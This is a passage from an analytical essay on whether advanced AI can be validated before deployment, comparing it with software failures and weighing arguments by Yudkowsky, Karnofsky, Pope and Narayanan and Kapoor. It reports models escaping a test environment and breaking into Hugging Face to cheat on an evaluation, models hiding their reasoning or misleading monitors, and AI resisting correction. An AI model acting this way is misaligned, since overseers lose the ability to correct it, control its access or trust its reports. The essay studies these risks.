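Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the lack of a second chance central to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that researchers can study an AI and correct their mistakes until it is capable of overpowering humanity, after which a serious mistake is permanent. Researchers can gather evidence only before that point, but their methods must work after it, under conditions that differ in the most important respect. In 2012 Yudkowsky had defended the prospects of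 a carefully designed AI with a well-chosen proof. In the book, he and Soares discuss models that developers train without understanding how they work, and conclude that building a superintelligent one by anything like current methods would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to space probes, which engineers can't reach after launch, to nuclear reactors, which can go out of control faster than people can react, and to computer security, where attackers search for the rare case that the designers missed. Engineers can often correct a space probe's software by radio. In 2024 they restored Voyager 1, about 24 billion kilometres away, by moving its code out of a failed memory chip. In 1982, however, a faulty command to the Viking 1 lander on Mars disrupted its antenna pointing, and engineers could not send another command to undo the damage. They can correct a distant system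 only while it still receives and acts on their commands. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals to prevent people from correcting it.

By 2022, Karnofsky had become less confident in the experiments he recommended in 2012. His essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* gave four reasons why they might mislead, each with an analogy. An AI might learn to hide bad behaviour from testers, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong passed drug tests while doping. It might behave well only while people had power over it, as two of King Lear's daughters did until he gave them his kingdom. Present-day systems may lack the abilities that would make later ones dangerous, so studying them is like testing a medicine meant for people on mice. And systems far more capable than people might be so unfamiliar that nobody could prepare for them, like a first meeting with extraterrestrials.

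His example of King Lear goes further than Parnas's objection. Parnas objected that nobody could stage a realistic nuclear war, but a sufficiently good simulation would in principle have been a fair test. Lear could not have tested how his daughters would behave in power while keeping the power himself. A false abdication would have tested them only as long as they believed it was real.

### The argument in steps

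These writers make different versions of the argument, but its common form is roughly this:

1. Before use, developers can test a complex system in only some of the situations it will meet.
2. People's theories of how complex programs work have been a poor guide to the remaining situations.
3. Complex programs have become reliable mainly because people corrected their failures in use.
4. Nobody can rehearse the decisive situation for advanced AI, in which it first has the power to resist correction, and people may be unable to correct a failure there.
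5. So before that situation arises, people should have little confidence that the AI will behave as they intend.

The software record strongly supports the first step, since even a function of two numbers has too many possible inputs to test them all. Its support for the second is mixed. Developers at Ericsson failed to predict most of the classes that would change, and the Therac-25's makers were badly wrong about its safety. But CompCert's proved sections survived years of searching for faults, and engineers who knew the date and cause of the year 2000 problem repaired most of it in time. It would be fairer to say that people have predicted untested behaviour well where they had a precise specification and a good model of the software's surroundings, and often badly where they lacked either.

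The third step is true of most large programs, including the telephone network, because thousands of customers run into faults, like those in the IBM figures, that no practical test would find. But "in use" has to include simulators and trial runs, because the Shuttle's programmers found most of their errors before a flight. If realistic rehearsal can reveal many of the faults that real use would, the argument depends heavily on whether such rehearsal is possible for advanced AI.

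Counts of software faults cannot establish this fourth step. It needs separate evidence that an AI could become able to resist correction, that it might do so, and that weaker systems would not give people enough warning and practice beforehand. Some of this evidence could come from experiments on trained models, and some would have to come from arguments about how quickly AI will gain abilities and how much control people will give it. Parnas did not need an equivalent step, because people in 1985 agreed that the Soviet Union would try to defeat the system and that a nuclear war would be short.

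The fifth step follows from the other four only if people have no other good source of confidence, such as a proof of the right property or a design that limits what the AI can do. Because it is a conclusion about confidence, someone who accepts it could put the chance of disaster at 10% or 90%, or decline to give a number. Parnas mainly claimed that nobody could trust the missile defence. Karnofsky in 2012, and Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025, made the stronger claim that disaster was likely. To support that claim, they also need reasons to think that most of the ways an AI could depart from its designers' intentions would be catastrophic.

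## Does a record built on ordinary software apply to advanced AI?

The evidence that nobody can validate advanced AI before use comes mostly from programs that people wrote line by line. Those programs had no goals, and they behaved the same way whether or not anyone was testing them. Advanced AI may have goals, and it may behave differently when tested. Some differences between AI and ordinary software suggest that AI will be easier to validate than the software record implies, while others suggest it will be harder.

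### Faults that leave a system competent

Nearly all the faults in the software record crashed a program or produced a wrong number, as when the shop till's total returns to zero. The till doesn't then take further steps to hide the error or steal money. Such faults harmed people only if the program controlled something dangerous or somebody trusted the number. An AI that threatened humanity would have to pursue a harmful aim competently, over many steps, while people tried to stop it. One might therefore expect a badly made AI to be useless rather than dangerous.

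A similar objection came up in an online discussion of whether AI would usually be dangerous. Some people argue that an AI would probably be dangerous because most possible minds would not value what humans value. One participant replied that, by the same reasoning, software would usually crash or loop forever. The software people use usually does neither, because programmers don't choose programs at random.

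Quintin Pope gives a more technical version of this argument in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%, argues that powerful models vary much less than the range of possible minds suggests, because developers train them by similar methods on similar human writing. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image-recognition network with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers.

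Another participant in the online discussion agreed that most programs work after enough debugging, but thought that an AI able to improve itself rapidly would have to be right the first time. He compared building one to playing darts on a board where the inner bullseye wins a fortune and the ring around it kills everybody. In his view, nobody should throw until they are extremely good, even if most bad throws would miss the board.

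Debugging also changes which faults remain, because ordinary testing tends to remove incompetent versions first. Suppose developers produce 1,000 versions of an AI, of which 900 don't work, 90 do what they should, and 10 competently do something else. Only the last 10 are dangerous, or 1% of the total. Once the developers discard the 900 that don't work, the dangerous versions make up 10% of those left.

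There is now some evidence that a model can fail, in the sense of doing something its developers didn't want, and still act effectively. Fortune (2026) reports that models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI took real-world actions that nobody had approved, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*.

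These incidents show that a faulty AI can still be capable. Crash counts from older software are therefore little help in estimating how often AI will fail in this way, and they can't be used to argue that such failures will be rare. The incidents are too few to give a failure rate themselves. Nor does the attack show that these models wanted to harm anyone, since cheating would have earned them a better score on a task people had set.

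### Do trained models break as easily as code?

One misplaced instruction brought down AT&T's long-distance network. Trained models often keep working after much larger changes, and Pope uses this tolerance to argue that machine learning is unlike both computer security and rocket science, two fields Yudkowsky often compares it to.

A large language model passes text through a stack of layers, and swapping two neighbouring layers usually does little damage to its performance. Researchers can also do arithmetic on models. Let θ₀ stand for a model's original parameters, and θ_A and θ_B for its parameters after separate fine-tuning on tasks A and B. Then a model with the parameters

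θ₀ + (θ_A − θ₀) + (θ_B − θ₀)

is often good at both tasks. If one parameter was 0.50 originally, 0.53 after the first fine-tuning and 0.48 after the second, it becomes 0.51. Doubling a model's size usually works too, whereas doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tanks may make it explode.

Small mistakes are much more serious in security software. Websites add random characters to each password before scrambling and storing it, so that attackers can't look up the result in a ready-made table. If a programmer adds the characters after scrambling the password, doing so gives almost no protection.

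Readers replied that Pope's examples concern what a model can do, while Yudkowsky's rocket comparison was about aiming the model at the right target. A rocket may still fly well after someone doubles a number in its navigation program, but it won't reach the moon.

Experiments on fine-tuning partly support this reply. The GPT-4o model trained on insecure code still wrote coherently, so a test of its abilities alone would have given little warning of its malicious behaviour. But most models in the later repeat of that experiment showed no consistent effect. Good behaviour seems more fragile than ability in some models, but less fragile than a program that one wrong character can break.

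Gradual failure can also make faults harder to find. A programmer knows at once that something is wrong when a change crashes a program. But if a change makes a model slightly less honest, or slightly worse at one kind of work, people may attribute this to ordinary variation, as OpenAI's staff could easily have done with GPT-6 Astra.

Pope also argues that the comparison with security fails because training contains no enemy. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers switch to the ones it misses. But a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time doesn't become less effective with use. Pope considers such a method very close to a full solution.

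How reassuring 99% is depends on how often people use the method and what a failure costs. If developers train 70 powerful models, each with an independent 1% chance of turning out badly, the chance that all of them turn out well is

0.99^70 ≈ 49%.

That is an excellent record if people can correct the occasional bad model, but a terrible one if a single failure could be permanent.

Pope concedes that a sufficiently bad failure would create an enemy, the misaligned AI itself. He argues that researchers should aim to avoid creating that enemy, and that its possibility doesn't mean they face an opponent now. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Yudkowsky had already attributed the danger to any process that searches hard for unusual states of a system, whether or not that process is hostile. Training is such a process because it searches for parameters that earn high scores,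 and some of them may do so for the wrong reasons.

I think Pope is right that the brittleness of ordinary code is a poor guide to trained models' abilities, and that training is not an attacker. His examples give much less evidence about whether a model will keep its aims when its situation changes. He also warns against borrowing intuitions from other fields. That warning should apply to reassuring intuitions too, including his own suggestion that researchers learn from how children acquire values.

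### What each release can teach

If people can correct an AI's failures as they occur, predicting them matters less. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to be as transformative as electricity, but to spread over decades and remain under human control. Narayanan still expected that spread to take decades in a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*.

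They argue that an organisation will want to see an AI do well at unimportant jobs before trusting it with important ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts a similar system in charge of a factory.

Driverless cars developed roughly in this way. Each improvement let the cars drive in slightly harder conditions, which supplied data for the next improvement. This took more than two decades, because companies could safely expand testing only a little at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the market rewarded caution. Waymo became the leader, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its driverless-car unit. They believe safety helped cause these outcomes, although a handful of companies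 is too small a sample to prove it.

Feedback from use can still come at the expense of the people who depend on a system. The health software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected cases that doctors had already spotted. Hospital use exposed the mistake, but only after the tool had missed sepsis in real patients.

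People also learn from each release only about the situations that version meets. The Ariane 4 alignment software had a good flight record, but that record stopped being relevant at Ariane 5's speed. Similarly, a sufficiently capable AI would be the first version that could get away with resisting correction, so earlier versions' records would not cover that situation. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* quotes a researcher who expects models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully" and thinks many present safety methods would then stop working.

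Narayanan and Kapoor deny that greater capability creates this situation by itself. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change the world, and think people can limit its power even if its capability keeps growing. Engineers can give an AI only the access it needs for its task, make its actions reversible and add automatic cut-offs, like those stock exchanges adopted after the 2010 Flash Crash. *At a glance*, their guide to their own essays, summarises one as arguing that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts.

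AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controlling it will be enough if its aims are wrong. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) adds that a slow change can still differ in kind from earlier ones. If AI improved gradually, people would have more time to prepare, but their experience with weaker systems might still not apply to stronger ones.

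Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that although companies may take years to adopt a new technology, attackers don't have to wait for them before misusing it. A model that breaks out of a test probably doesn't have to wait either. OpenAI's models obtained access to Hugging Face before any release, although nobody had decided to trust them with it. This is some evidence against the view that risks come mainly from deployment.

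People did learn from the incidents, though. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other protections, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also released Astra in stages. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that it planned to make the model broadly available but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. These are the sort of corrections Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

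The public can't learn in this way from models that companies keep to themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic described "Model 2", which it used heavily for coding and generating data but had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than Anthropic's previous big jump. By November, the gap was reportedly much wider. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, summarising an Axios investigation, says that unreleased models at both companies were far more capable than the public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of them, a version of Claude, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

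The investigation drew on more than two dozen people but produced no measurement of the gap that outsiders could check. Keeping a model internal before release can be useful. OpenAI's staff noticed Astra's poor work on safety research while using the model themselves. But a company's staff use a model in fewer ways than the public does, and a model that writes the company's code already has important access. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

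Even a perfect run of releases would provide limited assurance. Suppose ten models in a row cause no irreversible disaster. If we treat every probability of disaster as equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next model also causes none is

(10 + 1) / (10 + 2) ≈ 92%.

This assumes that the eleventh model is like the first ten. The real chance that it is harmless could be much higher, because developers know other things about their models besides how many have been harmless, or much lower if it is the first that can resist correction.

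Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further observation might show the true risk to be zero. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. But astronomers took the asteroid seriously while the chance was 2%, and they could measure its path years before it arrived. Nobody knows whether weaker models will provide such early evidence about stronger ones. Releasing AI in steps is a good way to find failures that occur when little is at stake, but it may not reveal those that occur only once an AI has a lot of power.

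### A model can adapt to its tests

An AI model may behave differently when its inputs look like a test, so passed tests are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use than they are for ordinary software. A shop till, for example, adds up a basket the same way whether a tester or a customer scans it.

Training can also produce behaviour that escapes notice, even if the model never suspects a test. Suppose a model cheats on 1,000 practice tasks, an automatic monitor catches it on 900 of them, and training lowers its score each time it is caught. Ideally, the model stops cheating on those 900 tasks, which leaves 100 cases. But cheating in ways the monitor misses still earns high scores, so training may teach the model to cheat in those ways instead. If it does so on 600 of the 900 tasks and stops cheating on the other 300, 700 cases remain and the monitor detects none of them.

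Ordinary debugging also leaves undetected faults, but repairing a fault doesn't usually turn it into one that is harder to detect. Pope is right that training has no hostile intent, but the problem in this example doesn't require any. Employees who spoke to Axios had a similar worry. According to IBTimes UK, they said some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. The accounts are anonymous, so it is hard to say how common the behaviour is.

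Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important but ordinary engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to help detect deception, and add defences outside the model in case detection fails. Parnas's missile-defence programmers had no comparable access to Soviet decoys.

Developers can also run the same model many times from the same starting point. A participant in the online discussion suggested restoring an AI to its original settings between tests, so that it could not connect its actions with their consequences. The reset prevents the AI from remembering earlier tests, but it may still recognise a new test from its contents. Another participant said that a confined AI is also hard to test because the test must let it interact with the world enough to reveal how it would behave, without letting it do any harm.

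The AI case is harder on this point than the software record suggests. How much harder depends on how much models' suspicions change their behavior, which developers have rarely measured well.

### Can AI check AI?

As AI becomes more capable, it becomes harder to test but also more useful for testing. Models have already found flaws that people missed for decades and written proofs that would once have taken years. Kapoor and Narayanan see fuzz testing as a precedent. For years, automatic tools that anyone could download have found vulnerabilities on a scale that no unaided person could match. Defenders benefited because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. But the earlier spread of internet attacks did cause harm, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

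How far people need to trust an AI helper depends on the task. If it reports an input that crashes a program, anyone can run the program on that input to check. If it writes a proof, a checker can examine every step. But if it searches a program or another model and reports finding nothing wrong, the report is harder to confirm. The helper may have missed a problem because it lacked the skill or because it didn't try. Astra's poor work on safety research is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

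Narayanan and Kapoor describe one arrangement in which simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable but less reliable ones. This works if the simpler system can evaluate what the more capable one is doing. A simple monitor can check whether a payment exceeds £10,000, but it may be unable to predict what a new protein would do in the human body.

The helper also needs to make different mistakes from the model it examines. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a helper is sound, in which case it misses a serious fault only 5% of the time. There is a 10% chance that it shares a weakness with the model and always misses the fault. Then the chance of missing the fault in one search is

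0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 14.5%.

Ten independent searches by the same helper would reduce this to just over 10%, and a thousand would not get it below 10%. Helpers from different developers may do better, but the experiments on separately written programs suggest they will share some weaknesses.

Developers can test a helper by planting faults and counting how many it reports, as Panko did with his students. This would measure the helper's skill and some kinds of dishonesty, provided it can't tell which faults are planted. If it can, the measurement has the same problem as the tests the helper was supposed to improve.

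### Accidents in tightly connected systems

Adding monitors and checkers also gives a system more parts that can interact in unexpected ways. Such interactions are central to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which he developed after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are nearly unavoidable, given enough time, in systems whose parts both interact in complex ways that operators can't easily follow and are *tightly coupled*, meaning that trouble in one part quickly affects others.

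A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can take over a sick professor's class. A railway is tightly coupled but fairly simple, since most of its interactions follow a predictable sequence. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. In 1990, AT&T's network behaved much as Perrow's theory would predict when each recovering switch disabled its neighbours.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, applied the theory to AI. Older translation programs worked in separate steps, and developers could check the result of each step before it reached the next. A modern neural network does the whole job in one step, which removes those checkpoints. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledged that AI was not yet tightly coupled, because few systems passed the output of one model to another, but they expected this to change.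 AI agents that write programs and audit each other's work are already a step toward tighter coupling.

They also added two properties to Perrow's list. AI is widely available, so many more people can cause an accident with it than with a nuclear reactor. It is incomplete because developers accept a model that works only some of the time and may do worse on unfamiliar data.

For example, they imagine a language model connected to a car's brakes and steering. Requiring the driver to confirm each operation on a screen would loosen the connection and give people time to catch a mistake. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who must approve every action tend to start approving without checking, much as the Therac-25 operator did. A confirmation screen probably helps most if it appears rarely.

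The theory is much less useful for predicting how often accidents will happen. If a system has a constant, independent chance p of a serious accident each year, the chance of at least one in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n,

which approaches certainty as n grows, however small p is. With a 10% chance each year, an accident becomes more likely than not within seven years. With a 0.1% chance, it takes almost 700. In both cases an accident is "only a matter of time", but one system might be intolerable and the other safer than anything it replaces.

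Complexity and coupling are also hard to measure, and people can easily judge a system too complex after it has failed. Some organisations seem to manage both well. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found that constant training and a willingness to report mistakes helped them avoid serious accidents for long periods. But these organisations had years of practice with much the same equipment, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months.

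Perrow's theory is about accidents that no part of the system is trying to cause. It therefore gives us a reason to worry about connecting AI systems to one another even if none of them would ever resist correction, but we can't use it to predict whether an AI would resist.
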